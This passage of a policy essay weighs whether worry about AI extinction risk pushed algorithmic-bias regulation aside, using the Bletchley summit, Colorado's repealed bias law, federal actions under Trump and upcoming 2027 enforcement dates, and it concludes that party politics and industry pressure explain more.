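If talk of extinction pushed bias out of policy, policy should have neglected bias most when such talk was most common, and officials should sometimes have cited advanced AI as their reason. The Bletchley summit fits this pattern, since Sunak chose the agenda because of catastrophic risk, and bias got less time as a result. The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute fits only in part, because it came during a lull in such talk.

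Colorado's bias law does not fit the idea that concern about extinction displaced concern about bias. Legislators passed the law a year after the extinction statement and repealed it almost four months before Coxon resigned. When extinction filled the news that autumn, the state continued to write rules for the law's replacement. Musk had signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047 before his company, xAI, sued Colorado, but the lawsuit was about freedom of speech and did not depend on any claim that extinction was more important.

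Party politics and pressure from industry explain more of what happened. Trump's revocation of Biden's order, the change at NIST and the Justice Department's intervention all followed a change of president, and his officials gave ideology and competitiveness as their reasons. Party alone can't explain the outcome in Colorado, where a Democratic governor signed both the law and its repeal, and some Republican senators supported each. Industry's complaints about cost and the prospect of losing in court also mattered there. The European Commission, independently of Trump, also wanted to reduce the burden on business.

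Concerns about present-day bias and about advanced systems rose and fell together for about two years. Both gained from the attention to AI in 2023, in Biden's order and in the AI Act, and both suffered setbacks in Washington in early 2025. After that, California and New York passed laws on advanced systems, while the federal government attacked Colorado's law on bias. The laws on advanced systems had fewer potential opponents and did not involve courts in arguments about race.

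Officials' stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because officials are unlikely to admit that warnings of extinction distracted them from biased software. Nobody can count the bias bills that legislators might have written with more time, either. The record therefore can't rule out a small effect. But distraction is a poor explanation for the largest legislative defeats, because opponents of those laws stated their objections to them.

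Enforcement will soon provide better evidence. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), Colorado's new law and California's privacy rules for automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how often it gave companies time to correct a violation.
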